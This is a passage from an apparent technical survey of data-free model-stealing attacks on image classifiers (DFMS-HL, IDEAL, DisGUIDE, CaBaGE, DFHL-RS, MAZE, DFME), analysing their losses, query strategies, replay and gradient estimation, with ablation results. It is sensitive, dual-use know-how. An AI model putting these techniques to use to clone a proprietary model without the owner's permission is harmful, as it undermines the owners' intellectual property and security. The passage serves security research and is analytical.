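$$\mathcal{L}_{div} = \sum_{j=1}^{K} \alpha_j \ln \alpha_j, \qquad \alpha_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} q_j(x_i)$$

The generator lowers $\mathcal{L}_{fake} + \lambda_{div}\,\mathcal{L}_{div}$, where the constant $\lambda_{div}$ sets the weight of the second term. With ten classes and an even batch, every $\alpha_j$ is 0.1 and the loss is $10 \times 0.1 \times \ln 0.1 = -2.30$, its lowest possible value. If one class has half the probability and the other nine share the rest equally, the loss is

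$$0.5 \ln 0.5 + 9 \times 0.0556 \ln 0.0556 = -1.79$$

If the whole batch falls into one class, the loss is 0.

The loss pushes the generator more strongly toward balance as the imbalance grows. Moving a small amount of probability $\varepsilon$ from a common class to a rare one changes the loss by about $\varepsilon(\ln \alpha_{rare} - \ln \alpha_{common})$. In the example with half the probability in one class, the change is $-2.2\varepsilon$, and in an even batch it is zero.

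The gradient also differs between images. If the clone gives an image probability $q$ for the common class and $1-q$ for a rare one, the gradient on each of the two scores is proportional to $q(1-q)$. This is 0.25 when the clone gives each class 50%, and about 0.01 when it gives one of them 99%. So when a batch contains too many frogs, the loss mostly changes the frogs the clone is unsure about and barely changes the ones it classifies confidently.

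An even average doesn't guarantee that any image clearly belongs to a class. If the clone gives every image in the batch 10% for every class, the averages are again 0.1 and the loss is again −2.30. The entropy of the averages splits into two parts:

$$H(\alpha) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} H(q(x_i)) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} D_{KL}\left(q(x_i)\,\|\,\alpha\right)$$

The first part is the clone's average uncertainty about each image. The second measures how much the clone's probabilities for each image differ from the batch average. Ten clear images, one from each class, score 0 on the first and 2.30 on the second, while ten images that the clone can't classify at all score 2.30 and 0, so the class-diversity loss is the same for both batches.

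Addepalli and colleagues wrote that the class-diversity loss evens out the classes when the individual outputs are "peaky", meaning concentrated on one class. DFMS-HL lacks the confidence term that encouraged such outputs in DeGAN, but its other losses may have the same effect. Cross-entropy with hard labels pushes the clone towards assigning 100% probability to a single class on images like the ones it trains on, and the adversarial loss penalises images that look nothing like the proxy data. In Sanyal and colleagues' experiment with shapes, the labels became nearly uniform across the ten classes with the class-diversity loss and stayed skewed without it.

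DisGUIDE and CaBaGE both keep this loss from DFMS-HL but drop the discriminator. Wang and Luan name the loss as one of the two terms that adapted this kind of attack to hard labels. CaBaGE also balances the classes at two other points. Before querying, it generates more images than it needs and uses the clones' predictions to pick an equal number from each class, as far as the available images allow. After querying, it stores the images by returned label and draws equally from every class when it trains on them again. This second step relies on the victim's labels, so errors in the clones can't distort it.

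### What the ablations show

When Sanyal and colleagues removed the class-diversity loss in their test with shapes and an AlexNet victim, accuracy fell by about 6 percentage points. The clone's gradients reach the generator only through this loss, so the drop also measures how much accuracy the attack gained in that setup by using the clone in place of the victim. Accuracy fell by 10 points when they stopped updating the discriminator, so keeping the images plausible seems to have mattered at least as much as spreading them over the classes.

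The exact weight of the loss has little effect on the clone's accuracy. With ten CIFAR-100 classes as proxy data, Sanyal and colleagues varied $\lambda_{div}$ from 100 to 1,000, and accuracy stayed between 69.13% and 69.66%. They chose 500 for CIFAR-10 and 100 for CIFAR-100. Differences of half a point are well within chance, given that DisGUIDE's result over five runs has a 95% confidence interval of ±1.74 points. A small effect also makes sense because the loss's gradient vanishes once a batch is balanced, so a larger weight only restores the balance faster.

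The choice of clone network matters far more. Against a ResNet-18 victim, again with ten CIFAR-100 classes, the results were:

| Clone architecture | Clone accuracy |
|---|---|
| GoogleNet | 84.50% |
| ResNet-18 (same as the victim) | 83.37% |
| AlexNet | 79.37% |
| VGG-19 | 78.85% |
| VGG-11 | 74.59% |
| AlexNet-half | 62.64% |

Sanyal and colleagues conclude that deeper clones do better. That holds within the VGG family, but the eight-layer AlexNet beat the 19-layer VGG. A clone may also do better when its architecture is similar to the victim's. AlexNet-half reached 71.36% when it copied an AlexNet and 62.64% when it copied the ResNet-18, even though the ResNet-18 was about 11 points more accurate than the AlexNet victim.

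Liu and colleagues tested other clone architectures with DFMS-SL, the variant of the attack that uses full probabilities, and found no simple rule for which works best. Against a ResNet-34 victim, DenseNet-121, with 7 million parameters, reached 88.5% accuracy, while VGG-16, with 134 million, reached 79.3%. WideResNet-32 resembles the victim more than DenseNet-121 does, yet it reached only 83.2%. An attacker who doesn't know the victim's architecture can therefore lose many points of accuracy by choosing the wrong clone architecture, and can't check this directly without test images.

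### Unsteady progress

Every update to the generator changes the kind of images the clone trains on next, which can greatly affect the clone's accuracy. When Nguyen, Le and Le-Khac (2025) ran DisGUIDE on CIFAR-10 in *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction*, the clone's accuracy was 51.43% after 7.4 million queries and 74.10% after 8.8 million. An attacker needs labelled test images to tell a good moment to stop from a bad one. Sanyal and colleagues report the accuracy at which their clones levelled off, but their attacker has no such images and couldn't see that point.

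DFMS-HL has two features that may reduce the swings. The clone's learning rate, which sets the size of its updates, drops from 0.1 to 0.01 when the alternation begins and then keeps falling. The adversarial loss also encourages the generated images to resemble a fixed proxy set, which DisGUIDE doesn't have.

Nguyen and colleagues' attack, MetaDFME, makes the generator change more slowly instead. In each round, a copy of the generator takes two training steps and generates the query images. The original then moves only part of the way towards the copy, so it retains what successive rounds have in common. MetaDFME still uses the class-diversity loss. After 10 million hard-label queries, it reached 85.24% on CIFAR-10, compared with 81.82% for DisGUIDE in the same setup.

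Beetham and colleagues could not match the published accuracy of DFMS-HL. They reran it against their own ResNet-34 victim and got 79.61%, which they compare with a published 85.92%, but that figure is for a ResNet-18 victim. The published result for a ResNet-34 is 84.51%, so the shortfall is about 5 points rather than 6. This is still substantial, especially since they allowed 20 million queries, compared with 8 million in the original.

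### Label diversity on its own

Liu and colleagues tested whether balance across classes is useful enough to be the generator's only goal. Their attack without proxy images, DB-DFMS, trains the generator on the class-diversity loss alone. The victim in this attack returns full probabilities.

The result is part of their argument that variety in the victim's answers matters most. On CIFAR-10, the DB-DFMS clone came within about a percentage point of DFMS-SL's accuracy and agreed with the victim on 92.1% of test images, compared with 92.6% for DFMS-SL. DB-DFMS trained in about an hour, while DFMS-SL took more than 2.7 hours, mostly because of its long initial training. DB-DFMS also worked on a victim trained on an uneven version of CIFAR-10, with 3,200 to 5,000 images per class. It reached 78.3%, ahead of DFME (77.6%) and DFMS-SL (76.6%).

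The attack depends on the generator's convolutional layers. When Liu and colleagues removed them, the attack did no better than random noise. Convolution makes neighbouring pixels depend on each other, so even an untrained convolutional generator produces smooth patches rather than static. DB-DFMS therefore has a weak image prior, even though it uses no proxy images.

However, the victim's predictions on DB-DFMS's images had an entropy of 1.95, well below the loss's target of 2.30, which suggests that images the clone classified evenly were less balanced under the victim's classification. DFME also did well (86.9%), although its images had comparatively low entropy. Liu and colleagues infer that difficult images can also produce a good clone, and accept that diversity isn't the only factor.

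They also tried two other versions of the loss. One computes the negative entropy for each image separately, so it rewards images that the clone can't classify, which DeGAN's confidence term discouraged. The other counts only the clone's top class for each image. As described, this version can't train a generator, because small changes to an image don't change the counts, so the code presumably used a smooth approximation. Both versions produced good clones, though the original loss did best. The success of the first suggests that images the clone can't classify are still useful for training it. When the clone gives every class 10%, any returned label produces a large gradient, with an entry of −0.9 for the returned class.

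None of this shows that class diversity is enough when the victim returns only labels. Diversity should matter more in that case, because a missing class would do more damage, as with the missing 3s. But the hard-label attacks DisGUIDE, CaBaGE and MetaDFME all combine the class-diversity loss with a second loss that favours images on which two clones disagree.

Their reason for adding it points to a weakness in DFMS-HL, whose generator is not rewarded for finding images that the clone gets wrong. *Exploring Query Efficient Data Generation Towards Data-Free Model Stealing* argues that when the generator and the clone cooperate, the generator often makes images that the clone already classifies with high confidence, and the clone learns little from them. The rerun by Beetham and colleagues supports this. They paired their finished DFMS-HL clone with a second clone and trained a new generator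 to make images on which the two disagreed. With only 1 million more queries, accuracy rose from 79.61% to 85.06%.

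## Assigning labels to the generator and choosing useful queries

DFMS-HL uses the classification loss only to train the clone. Several other hard-label attacks also use it to train the generator. They assign each image a random class and train the generator so that the clone classifies the image as that class. The attacker then sends each image to the victim once and trains the clone on the label the victim returns. This gives the attacker some control over which classes to query, but it also tends to produce images whose labels the clone could already have predicted.

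### IDEAL

In *MEGA*, Hong, Huang and Chen (2022) train a generator to raise the clone's confidence in whichever class the clone ranks first. They reason that a well-trained classifier is confident about real photographs, so an image that gets a confident answer is probably a good query. But this loss lets the generator make images of the same class over and over. In *IDEAL*, Zhang, Chen and Lyu (2022) pick the class at random in advance, so every class gets about the same number of attempts.

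IDEAL runs in short rounds. A generator with new random weights first trains for five or ten steps while the clone stays fixed. This step uses no queries. The generator then makes one batch of images, the victim labels each image once, and the clone trains on those labels. With batches of 250 images, a budget of 250,000 queries lasts 1,000 rounds.

For a batch of $N$ images with assigned labels $y_i$, the generator lowers

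$$\mathcal{L}_{gen} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} -\ln q_{y_i}(x_i) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_k \ln \alpha_k$$

As before, $q$ is the clone's probability and $\alpha_k$ is its average over the batch for class $k$. The second term is DFMS-HL's class-diversity loss divided by the number of classes. Zhang and colleagues set $\lambda = 5$, so the class-diversity loss has a weight of 0.5 when there are ten classes.

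The first term fixes a weakness of the class-diversity loss, which can be as low for images the clone can't classify as for clear ones. If the clone assigns every image a 10% probability for each class, the total is $2.30 - 1.15 = 1.15$. If the images clearly belong to their assigned classes and cover them evenly, the total is about $-1.15$.

The published pseudocode probably differs from the program that produced the results. The pseudocode draws new random numbers and new labels at every generator step, but the generator receives only the random numbers, so its images cannot depend on the labels. Averaged over a random label, the first term becomes $-\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \ln q_k$, which is lowest when the clone gives all classes equal probability, not when it is confident in one. The method makes sense if each set of random numbers keeps its label through all the steps of a round.

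The table gives results for the most accurate victim Zhang and colleagues tested on each dataset. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and the ImageNet subset has 12 classes.

| Dataset | Victim network | Stated queries | Victim accuracy | Clone accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | AlexNet | 25,000 | 99.35% | 96.51% |
| Fashion-MNIST | AlexNet | 100,000 | 92.66% | 86.14% |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 100,000 | 95.28% | 87.65% |
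| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-34 | 250,000 | 93.85% | 68.82% |
| ImageNet subset | VGG-16 | 250,000 | 78.53% | 57.95% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-34 | 2,000,000 | 89.45% | 36.96% |
| Tiny ImageNet | ResNet-34 | 2,000,000 | 64.53% | 27.95% |

These budgets are far smaller than DFMS-HL's 8 million queries, but the true counts were probably higher. Rosenthal and colleagues found that the published code queries the victim with altered copies of each image and counts them as one query. The 89.45% for the CIFAR-100 victim also looks too high, since the ResNet-34 victim in the DisGUIDE experiments reached 77.52%.

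Another experiment shows that the assigned labels, though useful for making queries, can't replace the victim's labels as training targets. On SVHN, a network trained on the generated images without any help from the victim, presumably using the assigned labels, reached only 22.64% accuracy, while the clone trained on the victim's labels reached 87.65%.

### Why the generator restarts and stops early

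Zhang and colleagues removed parts of IDEAL one at a time. On CIFAR-10, the clone's accuracy fell from 68.82% to 62.68% without the class-diversity loss and to 55.32% without the restarts. Without the classification loss on the generator, it fell to 10.68%, about the same as random guessing.

The last figure seems to conflict with the attack by Liu and colleagues, which did well with a generator trained on the class-diversity loss alone. But their victim returned probabilities, their generator kept learning throughout the attack, and they used 20 million queries. IDEAL's generator has only a few steps to become useful. An untrained clone gives similar probabilities to every class, so the class-diversity loss starts near its minimum and barely changes the generator.

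The restarts probably help by making the generator find different images each time. They also leave IDEAL with almost no image prior, because the generator loses anything it learned about edges or colours at the end of each round. With restarts, the choice of generator matters little. In one comparison, the clone's accuracy was 55.81% with a DCGAN, 57.95% with the larger StyleGAN and 57.62% with a still larger transformer-based generator.

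The number of generator steps matters much more:

| Generator steps per round | 3 | 5 | 10 | 30 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 65.36% | 96.51% | 95.24% | 88.75% | 80.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | 30.25% | 57.56% | 68.82% | 62.45% | 58.69% |
| ImageNet subset | 26.38% | 52.59% | 57.95% | 48.67% | 41.73% |

Too few steps per round produce poor images, while too many produce images for which the clone already predicts the victim's answers. With 50 steps per round on CIFAR-10, the clone's accuracy on the generated images was 100%, measured against the labels it trained on. With ten steps, it was 63.78%, but the clone's accuracy on real test images was ten percentage points higher than with 50. The best number of steps also depends on the dataset. Using the best setting for MNIST on CIFAR-10 would lower the clone's accuracy by 11 points, and an attacker without test images has no direct way to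 find the right setting.

### What a confident image can teach

*Exploring Query Efficient Data Generation Towards Data-Free Model Stealing*, which introduces the QEDG attack, objects to cooperative attacks because the victim tends to return the label the clone already predicts. The result with 50 steps fits this objection.

The waste can be estimated from the bits of information in each answer. Suppose the clone's probabilities are accurate and it rates an image 98% ship, with the other 2% spread evenly over the remaining nine classes. The victim's answer then provides about 0.2 bits on average. If the clone rates an image half ship and half truck, the answer provides one bit, about five times as much.

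The objection is weaker early in an attack, when the clone is often confident and wrong. If the clone gives an image a 98% probability of being a ship and the victim returns "truck", the loss is about 6.1, compared with 0.69 for the evenly split image, so the mistake produces a strong correction. Such mistakes become rarer as the clone improves, so confident images are probably most useful at the start. This may help explain why IDEAL works at all.

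QEDG also assigns labels. In addition, its harmony and diversity losses are together meant to make the generator produce images that lie close to the decision boundary, where the top class changes, and that cover the boundaries of many classes evenly. In an ablation, the attack scored 23.1% with the harmony loss alone and 43.8% with all its parts. The whole gain of 20.7 points can't be attributed to the diversity loss, because the full attack also reuses old answers, gives some images extra weight and trains on altered copies. But the low score with the harmony loss alone suggests that a single loss on the generator is not enough.

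The same paper proves a theorem about victims that sometimes return the wrong label, for example because a defence changes some answers. If the victim is right with probability at least $1/2 + c$ on every query, an attacker who chooses queries actively needs only a logarithmic factor more of them than with a reliable victim. The usual method is to repeat each query and take the majority answer. With two classes and $c = 0.1$, about 230 repeats keep the chance of a wrong majority below 1%, and about 460 keep it below 0.01%. This works only if the errors vary between repeats, so it fails against a victim that always gives the same image the same wrong label. The theorem also doesn't establish how many queries a deep network would need even with a reliable victim, so it is little help in judging QEDG's efficiency.

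### High-entropy examples

An attacker can also generate an ordinary image and then push it towards the boundary, as the DFHL-RS attack does in *Data-Free Hard-Label Robustness Stealing Attack* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023). Its victim models were trained on adversarial examples as well as ordinary images, which made them harder to fool but less accurate. DFHL-RS tries to copy both their accuracy and their robustness (resistance to adversarial examples), so the exact position of the boundaries is important.

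The generator's loss combines assigned labels with the class-diversity loss, as in IDEAL. In each epoch it makes one batch of 256 images, which goes into a memory bank. The attacker then draws images from the bank, distorts them, and takes ten steps of the form

$$x \leftarrow x + 0.03 \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x H(q(x))\right)$$

where $H(q(x))$ is the entropy of the clone's prediction for $x$. Each step changes every pixel slightly in the direction that makes the clone less certain. The result is a high-entropy example, and the attacker sends it to the victim.

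An older method makes "uncertain examples" by optimizing for equal probabilities across all classes while limiting how much each pixel may change. Yuan and colleagues argue that these examples gather at the point where all the classes meet, while high-entropy examples spread along the boundaries between a few similar classes. They illustrate this with a small two-dimensional dataset.

The published formulas don't explain the difference. Uncertain examples are found by minimizing the divergence $D_{KL}(q\,\|\,u)$ from the uniform distribution $u$. This divergence equals $\ln K - H(q)$, so minimizing it is the same as maximizing the entropy $H(q)$. The experiments may have used the reverse divergence, $D_{KL}(u\,\|\,q)$, which heavily penalizes any class with a tiny probability and would push images towards the common meeting point.

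The limit on pixel changes seems to matter more than the objective. In a test starting from CIFAR-100 photographs, a clone trained on high-entropy examples correctly classified 50.12% of ordinary test images and 18.98% of adversarial ones. Switching to the older objective lowered these to 48.26% and 18.26%. Restoring the pixel limit instead lowered them to 48.86% and 15.90%. The limit keeps altered images looking natural to people, which doesn't help an attacker who queries with artificial images.

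The kind of query made a large difference in the full attack, which used no photographs. The robust accuracy below is for adversarial examples from AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. Both the victim and the clone are ResNet-18s.

| CIFAR-10 model | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | 82.57% | 47.91% |
| Clone from high-entropy examples (DFHL-RS) | 77.86% | 39.51% |
| Clone from uncertain examples | 74.24% | 34.41% |
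| Clone from adversarial examples | 67.78% | 27.89% |

DFHL-RS used 38.4 million queries, almost five times as many as DFMS-HL. When Yuan and colleagues halved this number, ordinary accuracy fell by two to four points and robust accuracy by three to five, depending on whether they reduced the batch size, the number of epochs or the number of clone updates per epoch. The class-diversity loss added only about one point of ordinary accuracy, perhaps because the assigned labels and the large number of queries already covered the classes fairly well.

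### Disagreement between two clones

Entropy measures how uncertain a single clone is, but a clone can be certain and still wrong. Two attacks from 2023, Dual Students (Beetham et al.) and DisGUIDE (Rosenthal et al.), each train two clones on the same images and labels, starting from different random weights. The generator's loss rewards images on which the two clones give different answers. On such an image, at least one clone's answer must differ from the victim's, so the victim's label will correct at least one clone.

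Beetham and colleagues express this with the triangle inequality. For clones $C_1$ and $C_2$ and victim $V$,

$$\|C_1(x) - C_2(x)\| \le \|C_1(x) - V(x)\| + \|C_2(x) - V(x)\|$$

Suppose there are two classes and the clones output (0.8, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.7). The absolute differences between these outputs add up to 1.0, so the clones' combined distance from the victim's output is at least 1.0, whatever the victim answers. If the victim returns class 1, the distances are 0.4 and 1.4, which add up to 1.8. The attacker can calculate the difference between the clones, and its gradients, without querying the victim.

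The left-hand side of the inequality is also zero when both clones make the same mistake, so training doesn't push the generator to produce that image again. Rosenthal and colleagues acknowledge that the clones could in theory settle on the same wrong answers, though this didn't happen in their experiments.

Choosing queries by disagreement also does not by itself ensure that they cover all the classes. This did limited harm on CIFAR-10, where Dual Students reached 78.72% with hard labels and 20 million queries, but with the same number of queries it reached only 9.77% on CIFAR-100. DisGUIDE, which adds the class-diversity loss, reached 62.04% on CIFAR-100 with 10 million queries. The two attacks differ in other ways, including DisGUIDE's replay of old answers, but the gap suggests that informative queries are of limited use if they leave out many of the classes.

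Attackers who use disagreement need not know the number of classes, whereas assigning labels requires a list of them. Beetham and colleagues also tested an attack whose clones started without such a list and gained an output whenever the victim returned a new label. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 78.72% to 74.95%. Rosenthal and colleagues use the same idea in all of CaBaGE's hard-label tests.

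DisGUIDE needed about 4 million queries to match the 84.51% accuracy that DFMS-HL reached on CIFAR-10 with 8 million. Part of this advantage may come from DisGUIDE averaging the outputs of its two clones when measuring accuracy, since an average of two networks is often more accurate than either alone. DisGUIDE also turns one in eight generated images grey, which appeared to raise accuracy from 85.54% to 87.93%, though the confidence intervals overlap.

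### Choosing among generated images

CaBaGE extends DisGUIDE by using eight generators, each of which produces an equal share of every batch. The class-diversity loss applies to the whole batch, so one generator can compensate for a class that another produces too rarely. In a test on CIFAR-10, going from one generator to four improved accuracy by 6.76 points and took no extra time.

CaBaGE's filter balances the queries across the classes. It keeps 250 of every 1,000 generated images, favoring those with the most disagreement. If a class has too few images, the filter fills half of the missing places with the images from any class that have the most disagreement, and the rest with random images.

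Rosenthal and colleagues added the parts of CaBaGE to DisGUIDE one at a time and ran each of 13 test settings nine times. A new form of replay significantly improved results in four settings. Adding the eight generators raised that number to eight, and the full attack raised it to ten. They conclude that every part helps.

The case for the filter is weaker than that count suggests, because the count compares every version of the attack with DisGUIDE. Compared with the version that lacks only the filter, the full attack had higher average accuracy in seven of the 13 settings and lower accuracy in six. The filter also lowered accuracy in three of four further settings with CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. For instance, accuracy on Tiny ImageNet with a ResNet-34 victim fell from 18.02% to 15.36%. Choosing the images on which the clones disagree most therefore doesn't reliably raise accuracy, even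 though such images are informative in principle. Rosenthal and colleagues note that the filter generally makes results less variable, which may be its main benefit.

More generator training seems to help when the goal is disagreement. On CIFAR-100 with hard labels, going from one generator step per query batch to eight added about 3.5 points. In IDEAL, too many steps made the clone worse, probably because longer training makes IDEAL's images easier for the clone, whereas in DisGUIDE and CaBaGE it produces images that cause more disagreement.

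### Reusing the victim's answers

The generator's images change as it learns, and a clone that trains only on the latest ones may lose what it learned from earlier ones. This is called catastrophic forgetting. The usual remedy is replay, in which the attacker stores old queries in a memory bank and trains the clone on them again.

DisGUIDE stores up to a million images with their returned labels. After each new batch, the clones train on three old ones, so they use each label about four times on average. CaBaGE replays 12 old batches for every new one, so it uses each label about 13 times. Dual Students has no such store. It worked best with five clone updates per generator update, and each clone update needs a newly labelled batch.

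The memory bank in DFHL-RS doesn't reduce the number of queries, because it stores images without labels and the attack alters each image again before sending it to the victim. Over 300 epochs, the generator makes 76,800 images and the attack sends 38.4 million queries, an average of 500 altered versions per image. Wang and Luan write that DFHL-RS reuses examples to reduce costs, but the reuse only means the generator makes fewer images. Yuan and colleagues say the reuse is meant to prevent forgetting.

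Ordinary replay also preserves any imbalance in the victim's answers. CaBaGE balances replay by keeping a separate store for each returned label. In one test with an MNIST victim and a budget of 25,000 queries, a version of DisGUIDE reached 11.35% accuracy in all nine runs. That is the share of 1s in the MNIST test set, so the clones had presumably learned to predict "1" for every image. With balanced replay, average accuracy rose to 48.58%.

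Both QEDG and CaBaGE focus on images the clone still gets wrong. QEDG gives extra weight to images on which the clone and the victim disagree. When one of CaBaGE's stores is full, it tends to discard images that the clones find easy, so the difficult ones stay longer.

Extra replay can also do harm. In CaBaGE's experiments with a VGG-16 victim trained on SVHN, with either kind of replay, accuracy fell as the number of replayed batches rose. The clones may have overfitted the stored images, and the attacker has no test set to check for this.

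### Free labels for altered copies

Image classifiers often train on flipped or shifted copies of their pictures, because a flipped picture of a cat still shows a cat. QEDG uses the same idea to get several training examples from each query. When the victim labels an image, QEDG gives the same label to flipped and rotated copies and trains the clone on those too.

The carried-over label is sometimes wrong. A 6 turned upside down becomes a 9, and a mirrored "turn left" sign means "turn right". Even when the meaning stays the same, the victim may label the transformed image differently. If it labels an upside-down truck as a ship, then "ship" is the right target for a faithful copy. Training on "truck" might make the clone more accurate but would lower its agreement with the victim.

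Flipping or rotating an image is most likely to change the victim's label when the image is near a decision boundary. If the victim rates an image 51% cat and 49% dog, a flip that shifts two points from cat to dog changes the label. QEDG's generator is trained to produce such images, which partly conflicts with its reuse of one label for transformed copies. Horizontal flips are probably fairly safe for CIFAR-10 victims, which are usually trained on mirrored pictures, but large rotations are less safe.

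The alternative is to query the victim about every copy, which is in effect what IDEAL's code does. The labels are then correct by definition, but the number of queries can be enormous. Rosenthal and colleagues count 162 possible versions of each CIFAR image (81 positions, each with or without a flip). When they corrected IDEAL's query count, they removed the copies altogether instead of giving them the original images' labels, so part of the resulting drop in accuracy may come from having less varied training images. A fairer test would keep the copies and measure how often the victim would have labelled them differently from the originals.

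### Adding a pretrained generator

IDEAL, DFHL-RS, Dual Students, DisGUIDE and CaBaGE all start with an untrained generator, but many of their techniques would work just as well with a pretrained one. Replay, extra weight for disputed images and labels for altered copies affect only the training of the clone, so DFMS-HL could adopt them without changing its generator. It could also apply CaBaGE's filter to its images, or use DFHL-RS's steps to push them towards the boundary.

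A disagreement loss requires a second clone and a new term in the generator's loss. Beetham and colleagues came close to testing this addition when they continued training finished DFMS-HL clones with Dual Students. Besides the gain on their own rerun, the extra training improved a clone from the original DFMS-HL work from 85.92% to 88.46% on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose only from 35.78% to 36.38%. According to the main text, the extra training began with a new, untrained generator, but a note in the supplement refers to fine-tuning the trained one. The experiment therefore shows that disagreement can improve a clone first trained with a pretrained generator, but it probably does not show what happens when both methods guide the same generator.

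Assigned labels are harder to combine with pretraining if the generator restarts from random weights in every round, because this would erase the image prior. The obvious solution is to reset it to the pretrained weights. The number of training steps would then need to be retuned, since a generator that already makes varied, plausible images may need fewer. DFMS-HL's adversarial loss might also help by discouraging patterns that the clone classifies as the assigned label but that look nothing like the proxy data. DeGAN's confidence term is a partial precedent, although it relied on the victim's gradients.

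The potential gain from informative queries seems largest for victims with many classes. On CIFAR-100, with the same number of queries, DisGUIDE reached 62.04%, while DFMS-HL reached 72.83% with photographs and 43.56% with drawn shapes. Informative queries therefore more than made up for the lack of drawn shapes, but not for the lack of photographs. It is still unclear whether they would add much to a generator pretrained on photographs.

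Other researchers have combined better queries with learned image priors, and Wang and Luan describe two of these attacks. QUDA (2023) is a label-only attack that uses reinforcement learning with weak generative priors. DFMS-DG (2024) uses a generator that combines a GAN with a diffusion model, which makes images by gradually removing noise. Wang and Luan report that DFMS-DG improves the clone even when the victim has had adversarial training.

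Work from 2025 puts more emphasis on selecting images than on retraining the generator. *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* first pretrains the clone on images from a diffusion model, then selects an equal number of images from each category and queries the victim once per image. Hondru and Ionescu's *Towards Few-Call Model Stealing* (2025), cited in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025), combines active selection of queries with images from a diffusion model. Selecting images this way leaves the generator, and therefore its image prior, unchanged.

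## What probability outputs add

If the victim returns a probability for every class, the attacker can train the clone on those probabilities, which are better targets than class names. The attacker can also use them to steer the generator, because they show how a small change to an image affects the victim's answer. Hard-label attacks have to steer the generator with the clone instead. Most published comparisons of probabilities and hard labels also change the loss or the query budget, so the raw differences don't measure the value of the probabilities alone.

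### Estimating the victim's gradient

MAZE and DFME train the generator to make images on which the clone's answer differs from the victim's, while the clone learns to match the victim on those images. Let the loss $\mathcal{L}(x)$ be the difference between the two answers for an image $x$. *MEGEX* (2021) explains that images with a large loss should be effective at updating the clone's weights. *MAZE* measures the loss with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_i p_i \log(p_i/q_i)$, where $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the victim's and the clone's probabilities for class $i$.

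The generator needs the gradient of this difference, part of which runs through the victim. A generator can have millions of weights, but a CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 values. Both attacks therefore estimate the gradient with respect to the image, then compute the rest exactly by backpropagation through the generator. To get the estimate, they nudge the image in random directions and query the victim again:

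$$\hat{\nabla}_x \mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} d\,\frac{\mathcal{L}(x+\epsilon u_i)-\mathcal{L}(x)}{\epsilon}\,u_i$$

Here $d$ is the number of values in the image, $u_i$ is a random vector of length 1, $\epsilon$ is the size of the nudge (0.001 in both attacks) and $m$ is the number of directions. The fraction is the slope of $\mathcal{L}$ in one direction, and multiplying it by $u_i$ gives a vector that points in a direction where $\mathcal{L}$ increases. The factor $d$ is there because a single random direction captures, on average, only $1/d$ of the gradient.

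The gradient estimates are very rough. DFME uses one direction per image, so its estimate is a random direction with the right sign. For an image with 3,072 values, the average cosine between that direction and the true gradient is about 0.014, where 1 would be perfect alignment. The method depends on getting the sign right. *Data-Free Model Extraction* reports that when the sign was flipped at random half the time, the clone's accuracy on CIFAR-10 never rose above 20%.

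Each estimate takes $m+1$ queries per image, where $m$ is the number of directions. MAZE uses ten directions, batches of 128 images, and five clone updates for every generator update, so a round takes $128 \times (11 + 5) = 2{,}048$ queries, of which only 640 train the clone. With DFME's single direction, five of every seven queries train the clone. DFME reached 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after about 10 million queries with one direction and 20 million with ten. In MAZE's experiments on CIFAR-10, ten directions worked better than one, so the best number of directions seems to depend on the rest of the attack.

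Rough gradient estimates are nearly as good as exact gradients. In one test, MAZE gave the attack the victim's true gradients. With budgets of 1.25 to 20 million queries, the clones were only 3.8% more accurate on average than with estimated gradients, and with 30 million the difference was negligible.

### Why the estimate fails with hard labels

Suppose the victim gives an image the probabilities (0.45, 0.50, 0.05), and a nudge of size 0.001 changes them to (0.4501, 0.4999, 0.05). An attacker who sees the probabilities can divide the change of 0.0001 by 0.001 to get a usable slope, but one who sees only labels gets class 2 both times, so the victim's contribution to the slope is zero. $\mathcal{L}$ may still change slightly because the clone's output changes, but the attacker can calculate that part without querying the victim.

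Very occasionally, a nudge crosses a decision boundary and the label changes. If $\mathcal{L}$ then changes by 1, the formula multiplies this change by $3{,}072 / 0.001$, which is about 3 million. Almost all the estimates are therefore zero, and a few are enormous. Averaging over more directions would eventually help, but would take far too many queries.

Even with probabilities, the method needs a victim that accepts very precise inputs. A nudge of length 0.001, spread over 3,072 values, changes each one by about 0.00002 on a scale from −1 to 1. Ordinary image files store 256 levels per colour, so the smallest change they can record on that scale is about 0.008, roughly 400 times as large. The benchmark victims accept unrounded values, but a service that takes ordinary image files would never receive the nudge because rounding would remove it.

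### Better targets for the clone

In the earlier example with three classes, the clone gave an image the probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and the victim returned class 2. If the victim returns the soft label (0.45, 0.50, 0.05) instead, the gradient on the clone's raw scores is (0.15, −0.20, 0.05) rather than (0.6, −0.7, 0.1). A training step with either label lowers the scores for classes 1 and 3 and raises the score for class 2. But training on the soft label stops lowering the clone's probability for class 1 once it reaches 45%, while training on the hard label keeps lowering it towards zero.

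The two kinds of label can even move the clone's score for a class in opposite directions. If the clone outputs probabilities (0.3, 0.6, 0.1), it already ranks class 2 first but is more confident in that class than the victim is. Training on the soft label then lowers the score for class 2 (gradient 0.10), while training on the hard label raises it further (gradient −0.40).

DFME goes a step further and recovers the raw scores behind the probabilities. If the victim's scores are $v_1, \dots, v_K$, then $\log p_i = v_i - \log\sum_j e^{v_j}$. The last term is the same for every class but varies from image to image, and the attacker doesn't know it. DFME removes it by subtracting the mean log-probability:

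$$v_i^{*} = \log p_i - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\log p_j$$

The result equals $v_i$ minus the victim's mean score, so the recovery is exact if the scores average zero. In the three networks that *Data-Free Model Extraction* tested, the mean score was within about 0.00002 of zero. This is probably because the networks were trained with cross-entropy, whose gradients on the scores sum to zero, so training never pushes the average up or down. Plain log-probabilities were off by about 4 to 5, as large as the scores themselves.

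For the soft label (0.45, 0.50, 0.05), the log-probabilities are −0.80, −0.69 and −3.00, with a mean of −1.50. Subtracting the mean gives recovered scores of 0.70, 0.80 and −1.50. A hard label can't be converted this way, because it amounts to a probability of zero for every class but one, and the logarithm of zero is undefined.

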